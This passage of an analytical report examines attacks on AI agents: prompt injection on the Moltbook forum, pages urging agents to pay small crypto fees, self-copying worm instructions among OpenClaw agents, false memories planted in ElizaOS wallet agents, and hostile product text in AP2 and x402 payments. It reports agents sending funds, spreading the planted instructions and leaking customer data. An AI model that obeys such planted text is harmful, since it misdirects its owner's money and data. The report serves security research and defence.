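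This campaign makes the Simula percentage hard to interpret. Riegler and Gautam's data cover the same day but contain only 60 injection posts from thehackerman. They may have stopped collecting before the later bursts, or their collector may have missed those posts. If they had collected all 1,884, their percentage would have been several times higher, even though the number of attackers would have barely changed. On a forum with weak posting limits, the share of hostile posts mostly reflects how often a few operators run their scripts.

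The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* attributes most of the prompt injection that researchers observed on Moltbook to one malicious actor. In Simula's own counts, a single account wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing commands for Moltbook's interface and 18 of the 21 items matching patterns of manipulation. But the main source of posts with injected instructions, thehackerman, wrote only 60 of the 506, or 12%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over the forum's first 40 days, ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of all the toxic, manipulative or malicious items.

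It is harder to tell how much of the material people wrote themselves. SecurityWeek reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026) describes how a researcher joined in disguise and found mostly spam and scams. Moltbook added a test in early February meant to keep people out, but 10a Labs notes that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model. It also cites an estimate by Li that people may influence most of the active accounts.

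Even a genuine agent on Moltbook works from files its owner wrote. If the owner tells it to run scams, it may write every word of the scam itself. 10a Labs argue that their findings don't depend on who wrote the text, because it is equally dangerous to the agent that reads it. This is true for the victim, but authorship matters more for claims that agents have spontaneously begun to attack one another. Moltbook provides very little evidence for those claims.

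For a while, an attacker could also have posted under another agent's name, whatever model that agent used. Wiz discovered an exposed key that gave anyone who found it read and write access to Moltbook's entire database, including 1.5 million login tokens. Moltbook quickly fixed the problem after Wiz reported it, but until then agents had no good reason to trust a post just because it came from a familiar account.

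### Web pages that ask agents for a small payment

Agents that search the web can encounter similar text without joining a forum. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when a person or agent looked for help installing the library.

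The page claimed that the user needed a $3 developer licence to get rid of an error. The attacker repeated the claim in text placed outside the page's visible area and in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. Zscaler's researchers think an agent may give this data extra weight because it looks like a factual description of the product. The page offered the choice of paying by card or sending about 0.0012 ether to a fixed address, and it generated a fake licence key for anyone who paid in cryptocurrency.

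This trick resembles the one that beat Freysa. The owner has asked the agent for help with some code, and the page presents a payment as a normal step in the job, without openly telling the agent to disobey its owner. A person could fall for it too, and the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

Zscaler built an agent with web browsing and payment tools and tested it with 26 language models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Flash, which is Bankr's basic model. The test took place in a sandbox with no real funds, and the agent had no spending limit. A limit would probably have made little difference, since many sensible limits would allow a $3 payment. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small amounts to stay within such limits and avoid fraud alerts.

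The 4 in 26 figure is the share of models that paid, not the chance that an agent in everyday use would pay. A model that refused in this test might pay on another visit, but most owners don't give a coding assistant a payment tool.

There is no evidence that the page took money from any real agent. The attacker's Ethereum address had received larger payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the 0.0012 ether the site requested. This check doesn't cover card payments, the site's other payment method, because they don't appear on a blockchain. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless states that agents made unauthorised payments and that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry labels this summary as AI-generated. Zscaler's report describes real malicious websites and simulated payments, and the summary seems to have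 conflated the two.

Zscaler also examined a fake version of DeBank, a site where people track cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to rank the fake address as the official one. No model accepted the fake when the researchers supplied the genuine site for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown the fake page alone. A wallet agent that searches for a service by name may be vulnerable in much the same way.

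### Instructions that copy themselves

A planted post could reach more agents if those that read it passed it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes malicious text containing instructions for a model to perform some task and to repeat the text in its output, where the next agent will read it. The paper studied language models working together in a single system, leaving later work to examine whether this would work between separate agents with their own files and owners.

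In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by copying itself, and this one is written in ordinary language. An infected agent greets a newcomer in a shared channel with what looks like setup advice. If the newcomer accepts, it writes the advice into its own file of standing instructions. OpenClaw loads this file at every start, giving the advice the same authority as the owner's rules. The advice tells the agent to carry out a harmful task and, whenever it is active in a shared channel, to send the same advice to others.

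In the notation of the first section, the text enters as d (outside data) and returns as k (supposedly fixed knowledge). k can change because OpenClaw agents can edit their own standing instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding about the checklist suggests that an attacker would want to reach the file holding these instructions because agents seem to follow them much more reliably than advice they come across.

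Zhang and colleagues had the infected agent share a link to a web page, recommend a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or send the text directly. They combined these three routes with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the text, carried out the task after a restart, and then passed the text on.

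The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Malicious skill packages were the most effective route at 82%, compared with 55% for direct text and 51% for links. The researchers had installed them in advance, which may have made this route look easier than it would be in practice.

Repeated attempts also helped. The infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and start again twice if it failed. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% after one attempt and 78% after up to three. Some agents refused to perform the harmful task but still passed the text on, so an owner who looked only for damage would miss them.

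Instructions also spread further when their wording stayed the same. In another 90 chains of up to five agents, skills travelled 4.8 steps on average and links travelled 4.1, because the file or page did not change as it was passed on. Text that the agents retyped travelled only 3.0 steps, because the models reworded it and an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague.

None of the three tasks involved stealing cryptocurrency. The agents collected details about their computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further commands from an address that the attacker controlled. Those commands could presumably include a payment order for an agent with a wallet, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that. A model that edits a text file when an untrusted source suggests it might still refuse to send money. The study also didn't include any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

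Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, did a similar study of three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. In each framework, a single message led to a chain of three infected agents, and a further chain crossed from one framework to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because the agents' scheduled checks exposed them to the text and later reopened the infected files.

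Researchers noticed that a model was more likely to obey planted text when the software loaded it as part of the user's message than when it loaded it among the background instructions. Scheduled task lists are often loaded as part of the user's message, so text that began as a stranger's comment can end up in the part of the input that an agent is most inclined to obey.

Zha and Wang give less evidence than Zhang and colleagues of how often this works. They report that the chains succeeded but not how many failed. The two models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but both are small, older models. Both studies used isolated test systems, so neither is evidence that a worm has spread among agents in actual use.

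*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less controlled experiment in a more natural setting. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and permission to change their own instructions. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the eleven main cases, an agent shared a corrupted file of harmful rules with other agents.

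That case involves one file, and there is no estimate of how often the same thing would happen. It also isn't a worm, because the file was shared only once and a worm needs the receiving agents to pass it on in turn. The agents in this study rarely acted without a person's prompting, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. Some attacks also failed, including a prompt injection broadcast to the agents, which they identified as a policy violation.

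### When a worm keeps spreading

Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises, on average, before its owner cleans it up. If this number, R, is above 1, the worm can keep growing. If it is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the worm disappears. A simple way to estimate it is

R = c × v × s

Here c is the number of agents that a compromised agent contacts before the clean-up, v is the share of those agents that read the message and have settings that allow infection, and s is the attack success rate among that share. The examples below use invented values for c and v.

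| Situation | c | v | s | R | New victims expected in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, every agent exposed | 5 | 100% | 63% | 3.15 | 3.2, 9.9, 31.3 |
| Small group, one agent in five exposed | 5 | 20% | 63% | 0.63 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Popular post, weak attack | 1,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 2, 4, 8 |

The first two rows have the same success rate, 63%, but only the first worm spreads. With that success rate and five contacts, a worm spreads only if v exceeds about 32%. In the third row, an attack that nearly always fails still spreads because each compromised agent reaches so many others. Its success rate of 0.2% is about what the players of Freysa achieved. The examples assume that fresh victims remain available, but as more agents become infected, v falls and growth slows.

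Zhang and colleagues make a similar calculation, assuming five contacts in each round, all of them exposed. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per round for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They write that any value above 1 guarantees an outbreak, which is slightly too strong, because a worm can die out early if its first few victims happen not to pass it on.

They then project what would happen among 40,000 agents if owners cleaned up some of the infected ones in each round. In their model, the share of agents that stay infected in the long run is

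1 − γ/β, where β = ln(1 + 5s) and γ = −ln(1 − g)

and g is the share of infected agents that owners clean in each round. For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, β is ln 3, or 1.10. If owners clean 5% per round, γ is 0.05 and about 95% of agents remain infected. If they clean half, γ is 0.69 and the share is still 37%.

These figures are probably too pessimistic. In the model, a cleaned agent can catch the same worm again in the next round, but an owner who has just removed a worm would probably change some settings. The model also assumes that the worm can reach any of the 40,000 agents equally easily. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, because real channels carry other messages and people may notice a strange request to edit a configuration file.

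The number of contacts is perhaps the weakest assumption, since it depends heavily on where agents meet. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. A worm that needs up to eight turns to persuade an agent would have little opportunity to do so there. It would have to work through a single post. After Moltbook told agents to visit every 30 minutes, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. A group chat in which agents regularly answer one another is closer to the conditions of Zhang and colleagues' test and probably gives a worm a better chance than Moltbook does.

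## False memories shared between agents and platforms

An agent that ignores a malicious message may still save it. Weeks later, the agent can retrieve the text as part of its own history while talking to someone else on a different platform.

### How a record gets into memory and comes back

When a new request arrives, the agent's software selects stored records to copy into the context. Some systems copy the latest records, and others search for the ones closest in meaning to the request.

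According to Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, ElizaOS keeps every conversation from every user and connected app in one external database and always reloads the recent ones. Developers chose this design because many ElizaOS agents serve DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote on spending and rules through a blockchain), and an agent is more useful to a DAO if it can remind one member of what the others decided last week.

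Neither ElizaOS nor the model checks who wrote a record. When a stranger asks for money, the model can notice that the request is odd. But a false record may show that the agent agreed some time ago to send all payments to a particular address. The model treats this as an earlier decision to act on, which is how the memory is meant to be used.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* compares an agent's memory to an employee's notebook in which someone has secretly written that a certain person's requests are already approved. The employee works normally until that person asks for something. The article's author and Hadis Karimipour, of the University of Calgary, examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memories. Some changed the agent's behaviour gradually or only after a trigger, and tests that looked at one step at a time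 could miss them. A developer who checks an agent right after a suspicious conversation may therefore find nothing wrong.

Patlan and colleagues use "indirect memory injection" for planting a false record through text that the agent reads, and "direct memory injection" for writing the record straight to the database. Direct injection is harder to carry out, but it lets the attacker choose the exact wording and leaves no message for other users to see. Indirect injection works only if the software saves the text in a form that later misleads the model.

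Indirect injection is older than wallet agents. Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* describes how a researcher planted false memories in OpenAI's chatbot. He later used the technique to make its Mac app send everything the user typed, and every answer, to his server. ChatGPT used memories only in later conversations with the same user, so each planted memory had one victim. In ElizaOS, one user's words can enter the context for every other user's requests.

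### The ElizaOS experiments

Patlan and colleagues first tried an ordinary prompt injection. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to it on X with a request to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent made the transfer on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value, so the researchers repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, where the agent sent them real ether.

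They then stopped the attack by putting tags around all text from X and telling the model to treat anything between the tags as data. The later version of their paper, for the Financial Cryptography 2026 conference, adds that ElizaOS blocks many simple injections even without this defense, so the first successful attack may not have been typical.

The tags stopped working when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. In those cases, no prompt-based defence on X blocked a malicious request. The agent's history contained a similar transfer, and the model apparently treated the new request as another of the same kind. This attack depended on the lucky timing of a real transfer, but an attacker who could plant a false record would not have to wait for one.

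The researchers planted a false memory by posting a long message on Discord, a group chat service. The message imitated the format in which ElizaOS stores conversations. It contained an invented exchange in which an administrator restricted payments to the attacker's address and the agent agreed, and it ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question, and ElizaOS stored the whole message. When an X user later asked the agent to send 0.001 ether to a different address, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead.

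The X user's request was innocent, so a filter on incoming posts would have found nothing malicious in it. The transfer took place on the Sepolia test network, and the X account appears to have belonged to one of the researchers. The published screenshots show only about a minute between the Discord message and the request on X. The test is therefore good evidence that a false record can cross from one platform to another, but it does not show how long such a record stays effective. The agent's reply named the address it was paying, so an attentive user would have noticed the theft, though not in time to stop it.

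To test direct injection, the researchers added an instruction to the database of an ElizaOS agent that handles transfers on Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains. The next legitimate transfer went to the attacker, again on a test network. The conference version omits this experiment because direct injection assumes a more powerful attacker.

Only the plain prompt injection therefore moved real money in these experiments. PointGuard AI's *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH* describes a much larger transfer, but Patlan and colleagues report none of that size. The number may be a garbled version of the 55.1% success rate in their benchmark.

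Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, responded to the research in an interview with Ars Technica. According to Tech Brew (2025), he said administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent makes a payment, but agreed that the work raises questions as agents gain more control over the computers they run on. HEAL Security's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots* reports Patlan's reply that the attack can defeat any role-based defence, meaning one that restricts which users may give which orders.

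Patlan is right about identity checks. The X user in the experiment could have proved who they were and still lost the money, because the false record changed the recipient, not the sender. But Walters's answer also covers validating the payment itself. Ordinary code outside the model would have caught the switch if it had compared the recipient with the address in the user's request. The disagreement is partly about who has to validate payments. Walters leaves this to the people who run each agent, and some of them won't do it.

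### What CrAIBench measures

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks and accompanying attacks, because a few successful attacks on one agent don't show how often such attacks work. CrAIBench extends AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection, and has three environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | Tasks | Attacks | Style of the malicious text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
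| Chain | Sends tokens, moves them between blockchains, locks them up to earn rewards | 32 | 64 | Blunt and written for one task |
| Trading | Places orders and exchanges tokens | 94 | 470 | Persuasive and plausible across many tasks |
| DAO/NFT | Votes, submits proposals and creates NFTs | 40 | 151 | The most manipulative |
| Total | | 166 | 685 | |

Besides the attack success rate, the researchers report benign utility, which is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack, which is the share it completes correctly despite an attack. The software compares the state of the simulated accounts before and after each run, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it did.

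By the paper's definition, utility under attack excludes runs with harmful side effects. In several results, though, this measure and the attack success rate add up to well over 100%, so the agent must sometimes have completed both the user's task and the attacker's. An owner who checks only whether the agent completed the user's task would miss those cases.

The main comparison uses four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the 135 multi-step tasks, with 564 attacks. The researchers placed the malicious text in material the agent fetched in one set of runs, and in the agent's memory in the other. They also tested three versions of the standing instructions: an ordinary one, one with security warnings, and one instructing the agent to ask the user to confirm every transaction.

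Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant of the four. Combining the three environments gives these results:

| Standing instructions | Tasks completed with no attack | Prompt injection succeeded | Memory injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 1.8% | 75.4% |
| Security warnings | 93% | 1.2% | 50.5% |
| Ask for confirmation | 75% | 1.1% | 39.5% |
| All three together | 87% | 1.4% | 55.1% |

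The paper's figure of 55.1% is therefore an average over agents with and without extra warnings. With ordinary instructions, three out of four false memories worked. Asking for confirmation cut this to about two in five but left many tasks unfinished, presumably because nobody was there to confirm them.

Confirmation worked surprisingly badly in the DAO/NFT environment, where false memories succeeded 59.7% of the time when the agent was supposed to ask first, but only 31.5% of the time with the general security warnings. One of the planted records there describes a vote as already approved and not needing confirmation. Such a record supplies the permission the agent would otherwise have to request, which may be why the rule gave so little protection.

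The other three models were more vulnerable to both attacks. Prompt injection succeeded in 34% to 45% of attempts against them, and memory injection in 63% to 82%. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead nearly eliminated successful prompt injection in this test but made a much smaller difference to memory injection.

Part of the gap between false memories and prompt injections may come from wording and placement. Both kinds of attack contained the same core text, but the prompt injections were wrapped in an "important message" that named the user and the model. The researchers chose this wrapper because it had worked best in AgentDojo's tests, but by 2025 a model may well have learned to resist it. The false memories came with a neutral line describing them as a summary of earlier work on the user's current task, and they sat right beside the user's request. Zha and Wang's study of worms found that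 models are more likely to follow text in that position. But real memory systems often present old records in a similar way, so the result is still useful evidence about them.

A smaller test outside finance had similar results. Patlan and colleagues gave Browser-Use, an agent that operates a web browser, nine tasks and tried to make it leak the user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, prompt injections and false memories each succeeded more than 80% of the time. Warnings and markers around fetched text stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single false record in the agent's memory still worked in a fair number of cases. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

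### From a planted record to a stolen payment

In CrAIBench, the researchers put the false memory straight into the model's context. They didn't have to persuade an agent to save it, and no search had to find it again. A real attack has to get through both of those stages first:

P(theft) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(obeyed, if retrieved)

The 55.1% is an estimate of the last term only. As a hypothetical example, if an attacker gets a record saved 40% of the time, and the software retrieves it for half of the payments where it would matter, the chance of redirecting a given payment is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.551, or about 11%.

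But a saved record can affect many payments. In this example, each payment made after the record is saved has a 27.6% chance of being misdirected. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five payments is misdirected is 1 − 0.724⁵, or about 80%. Multiplying by the 40% chance of getting the record saved gives an overall risk of about 32%. The benchmark's figure therefore overstates the risk to a single payment and is a poor guide to the risk over an agent's lifetime.

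The chance that a stored record reaches the model depends a lot on the software. ElizaOS always reloads recent history, so a new record is almost certain to reach the model at first, and presumably becomes less likely to as newer messages accumulate. An agent that searches by meaning may find a record months later, but only if the record's wording resembles the new request.

*InjecMEM* (2026) targets memory that an agent searches for relevant records. The injected text combines an anchor, meant to make a search return the record, with a command optimised to keep working among other text in a long context. A single interaction was enough to plant the text, and the command transferred between variants of the same model family. The researchers used harmless target outputs, so the work shows that planting and retrieval are feasible, but not that the method can move money.

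Newer benchmarks measure the stages that CrAIBench skips. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives separate scores for whether malicious text is written to memory and for what happens when a later session retrieves it. It covers OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) also records whether the agent's visible reply reveals the attack. This would have been useful in the Discord experiment, where the reply about flowers gave no sign of it. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows the false record through to the harm it causes and the later attempt to repair the memory. It also compares several memory systems.

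Zhang and colleagues' worm experiments also come closer to a complete attack, because the agent had to save the text before acting on it. But the agent saved it in a file of standing instructions, which it has more reason to follow than text from old conversations.

CrAIBench's models are also old by now. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so 55.1% is not an estimate for an agent set up today. If the pattern among the four models has continued, newer models should resist false memories somewhat better, but they should have improved less against false memories than against prompt injection. Four models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and developers may since have trained their models against this specific attack.

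### Training a model to doubt its history

Patlan and colleagues tried such training on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. Each example included a short piece of reasoning, generated by GPT-4o, that led to the correct action.

They tested the fine-tuned model on CrAIBench's 31 single-step tasks, with 121 memory attacks. Before fine-tuning, 85.1% of the attacks succeeded. Security warnings in the prompt reduced this to 55.4%, but they also lowered the model's utility under attack from 44.6% to 19.0%. After fine-tuning, 2 of the 121 attacks (1.7%) succeeded. Utility under attack rose to 85.1%, and the model did slightly better than before on tasks with no attack.

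When the researchers trained the model on correct answers alone, without examples of reasoning, 8.3% of the attacks succeeded, about five times as many as with the examples. When they trained it only on attacks, it completed about 80% of ordinary tasks instead of 87%.

This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it covers a narrow case. A single-step task might be one transfer with the recipient stated in the request, so the model can spot the fraud by comparing the request with the record. In a task with several steps, the agent may need its memory to look up the recipient or work out the amount. A model that learned to ignore its history could therefore do very well on single-step tasks and still fail at longer ones. The same group also wrote the attacks used for training and testing, and a thief who knew about the training would try a different attack.

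Detectors worked much less well than training. Patlan and colleagues tested three prompt-injection detectors on an agent running GPT-4o. The best of them, Meta's PromptGuard 2, still missed about half of the malicious records. DataSentinel hardly helped and raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary tasks. The researchers suspect that the detectors miss false memories because they look for text that gives orders, while a false memory reads like an order the agent accepted long ago.

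### One memory, several agents

The Discord experiment involved one agent with accounts on two platforms. It shows that users who share an agent's memory can harm one another, even if they use different apps and never meet. Patlan and colleagues also claim that one compromised agent can corrupt the memory of other agents using the same store, but they did not test this.

The paper's supporting example is a language model that beat the chess program Stockfish by editing the file that held the board position. Both programs relied on that file, but Stockfish isn't a language model, and nobody had planted a false memory. The paper's warning of wider damage on ElizaOS's own Discord server, where various bots help users, is also a prediction.

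The prediction is plausible because the second agent would be in much the same position as the X user's agent. It would load a record from the common store with no sign that another agent had written it on a stranger's behalf. The attack could still fail if the agents kept separate sections of the store, or if the second agent's software retrieved only records about its own work. An experiment with two wallet agents and one database would settle much of this and would cost almost nothing on a test network.

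The closest evidence from a commercial product concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the agent's memory that has since been fixed. The attacker's text reached the agent's persistent memory and other sources of trusted instructions, and could change its behaviour in later sessions. Habler warns that a poisoned record might also spread to other users or to subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a job.

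Habler calls the underlying problem trust laundering. Untrusted text gets mixed with trusted text, and the two become hard to tell apart. In a shared store, this could happen without any malicious agent. One agent might read a stranger's post and save an honest summary of it, and another might later read the summary as a colleague's finding. To prevent this, the software would have to record where each piece of text came from and keep that label through every summary. He recommends tracking origins in this way and giving memories an expiry date, which would at least limit how long a false record could keep redirecting payments.

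## Attacks when agents find, hire and pay one another

An agent on Moltbook can ignore all strangers and lose little, but an agent that hires other agents has to deal with them. It reads what unknown sellers write about themselves, accepts a price from one of them and sends money to the address that seller supplies. This gives a dishonest seller several chances to influence the purchase, some of which don't involve deceiving a language model.

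### One purchase in four stages

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a Spanish translation of a contract for no more than $10, and several other agents sell translations. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divides such a purchase into discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting.

In the discovery stage, the agent looks for a seller, often in a registry. Each registry entry describes what a service does, how to call it and sometimes what it costs. This description is the first place where a hostile seller can put an instruction for the buyer's model.

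ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for this stage, defines public registries that give each agent a lasting identity and collect feedback about its work. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues group it with systems that supplement the seller's own description with other signals, such as past behaviour or money that the operator puts at risk. These signals may help a buyer avoid a known fraudster, but a seller with a clean record can still write hostile text. Their survey also covers a method that ranks services by the payments they have received, giving more weight to payments from reputable agents. This should make it harder for an operator to climb the ranking by sending payments between his own wallets.

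Authorisation determines whether the agent may spend the money. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 for this purpose. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes the two modes of version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026.

If the user is present, the seller signs the final order. The agent then prepares a Checkout Mandate for the seller and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. The user approves both on a screen that no language model controls. Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the order's contents. If anyone changes the order or attaches the payment approval to a different order, the codes no longer match and the payment should fail.

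If the user is away, she signs open mandates in advance, which set limits such as a maximum price. The agent later uses its own key to sign closed mandates for a specific order, and the seller and the payment companies check that the order is within her limits. Many papers still describe an older set of three mandates, called Intent, Cart and Payment.

Execution is the payment itself, which x402 handles. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The translation service answers the agent's request with the web's status code 402, "payment required", and a bill that specifies the currency, amount, recipient's address and time limit. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that payment. A facilitator, usually a company, then checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. AP2 has an extension for paying through x402, so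 a purchase can use AP2 to record what the user approved and x402 to move the money.

In the accounting stage, the agents keep records that connect the payment to the order and the result. AP2 provides one receipt for the checkout and another for the payment. These would prove how much the woman paid and to whom, but not why her agent preferred that seller.

| Stage | What the seller supplies | What a hostile seller can attempt |
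|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A registry description | Give instructions to the buyer's model |
| Authorisation | Product text and the order that the user approves | Get the agent to choose a worse or dearer product |
| Execution | A bill with a payment address | Direct the money to the wrong account |
| Accounting | The finished work and a record of the order | Deliver poor work and point to a valid approval |

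*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that most security research on these protocols has concentrated on x402 and AP2. If a competing protocol has fewer known flaws, that may only be because fewer people have looked for them.

### Product text that changes the ranking

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested what happens when a merchant writes instructions into a product description. They built an AP2 shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The attacker's description told the agent to rank that product first, and the agent did so in all ten trials. In ten trials without the instruction, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. In six of the ten attacks, the top-ranked product clearly conflicted with the user's requirements, such as a preferred brand.

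The attack worked before anyone signed anything. The agent would then have prepared ordinary mandates for the attacker's shoes, and the signatures on them would have been valid.

The experiment was small, with one shopping task and one model. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. Debi and colleagues also measured the ranking, not the purchase. In the mode they tested, the user had to approve the order and could have noticed that the shoes were the wrong brand.

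In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested whether the attack could alter the signed order. They ran AP2's unmodified sample code with its default model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The hostile product text contained instructions to promote a product, demote a competitor, add an item, raise a price or redirect the payment. Of 50 trials, 28 (56%) ended in a validly signed order that did not match the user's request.

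In another test, the text included an instruction to look up a different customer's payment methods, and the agent followed it in 45 of 50 trials (90%). Debi and colleagues had earlier tried a version in which a dishonest user typed the request, and it exposed another account's data in two of ten trials. In the later study, the agent revealed a label such as the last four digits of a card, which is a breach of privacy but wouldn't let a thief spend money.

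The rates of 56% and 90% come from the third round of rewording. In the first round, the same attacks succeeded only 14% and 32% of the time, and only the wording changed between rounds. A seller who can test product text on the buyer's model could therefore succeed much more often than a first attempt would suggest. Results also vary widely by model. In a wider test of the lookup attack, Google's Flash-Lite model leaked data 95% of the time and its open model Gemma 4 only 5%.

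Louck and colleagues also tried false claims about stock that contained no instruction, a kind of attack that the next section takes up.

### What a signed mandate proves

Like a wallet's signature, a mandate's signature proves that the key's holder approved the order, but not that the order was a good one. Suppose hostile text leads the woman's agent to pick a translator that charges $9.50 instead of an equally good one that charges $3. The mandate will name the more expensive translator, the price will be under her limit, and every check in the protocol will pass.

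Aviv and colleagues make the same point about AP2 in general. The mandates protect an order after it is signed, but they don't protect the product listings, tool results and messages that shaped it. They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk in at least one of five common setups. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because they found no complete public deployment to test. The experiments therefore show what is possible with AP2's design and sample code, but they don't measure how often real shoppers lose money.

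AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that stopping prompt injection is infeasible and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in a mandate to contain the damage from these attacks and doesn't claim to prevent them.

This plan is sensible but has gaps. According to Louck and colleagues, AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one for absent users fills in a list of permitted payees and a range of amounts. The one for users who are present leaves these limits empty, presumably because the user will check the order. That check works only if the user reads the order carefully and knows what the alternatives were. Limits also can't prevent the leak of another customer's payment methods, because the agent looks these up before any mandate exists.

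A tight limit would still prevent some of the worst outcomes. If the mandate names the permitted payees, a seller can't divert the money to an unlisted account, however thoroughly it has misled the model. The seller can still influence the choice among permitted sellers at permitted prices, but the possible loss is much smaller.

### What the wallet's signature leaves out

In a card payment, the bank can check the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before releasing money. On a public blockchain, only the token's smart contract checks the payment, and it checks only the fields that the wallet signed, not the AP2 mandate.

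You and colleagues study the difference between what the user approved and what the wallet's signature permits. Let A(M) be the set of outcomes that a mandate M allows, and let R(σ) be the set of outcomes that somebody who obtains the wallet's signature σ could make the blockchain accept. The authority gap is everything in the second set that is missing from the first:

R(σ) \ A(M)

The woman's mandate might allow one payment of $9.50 to a particular translator for order 17, submitted by a particular facilitator before noon. In the most common form of x402, the wallet signs a message containing the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start time, an end time and a nonce, a number that prevents anyone from using the authorisation twice. The message has no field for the order or the facilitator, so anyone who obtains the signature could submit the payment, and a careless merchant could credit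 it to a different order at the same price.

The size of the gap depends on how the wallet authorises the payment. You and colleagues compare twelve methods, including these four:

| Method | Can the party submitting the payment redirect it? | Can an outsider submit it? | Could it pass for another order at the same price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token allowance, which lets a named party withdraw a set amount | Yes | No | Yes |
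| Permit2, a contract that moves tokens for a named party | Yes | No | Yes |
| The usual x402 method | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | No | No | No |

They confirmed their analysis with 31,800 trials on local copies of contract code, nearly all of it taken from live blockchains, and every trial came out as predicted. Because contract code gives the same answer every time, they suggest treating the trials as only 106 separate checks.

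They also examined 26,653 payments on the Base blockchain between May and November 2026, all in USDC, a dollar-backed currency. Nearly all of those they could decode came through known x402 facilitators. In 98.7% of the sample, anyone who held the signature could have submitted the payment.

This figure measures exposure, and the researchers observed no theft. Somebody who intercepted one of these signatures couldn't change the recipient or the amount, but could delay the payment or submit it early, which might make the merchant's own attempt fail. The typical authorisation had about five minutes left before it expired when it was used, though 0.6% had more than 30 days. The median payment was about half a cent, so there was little to gain from most of them.

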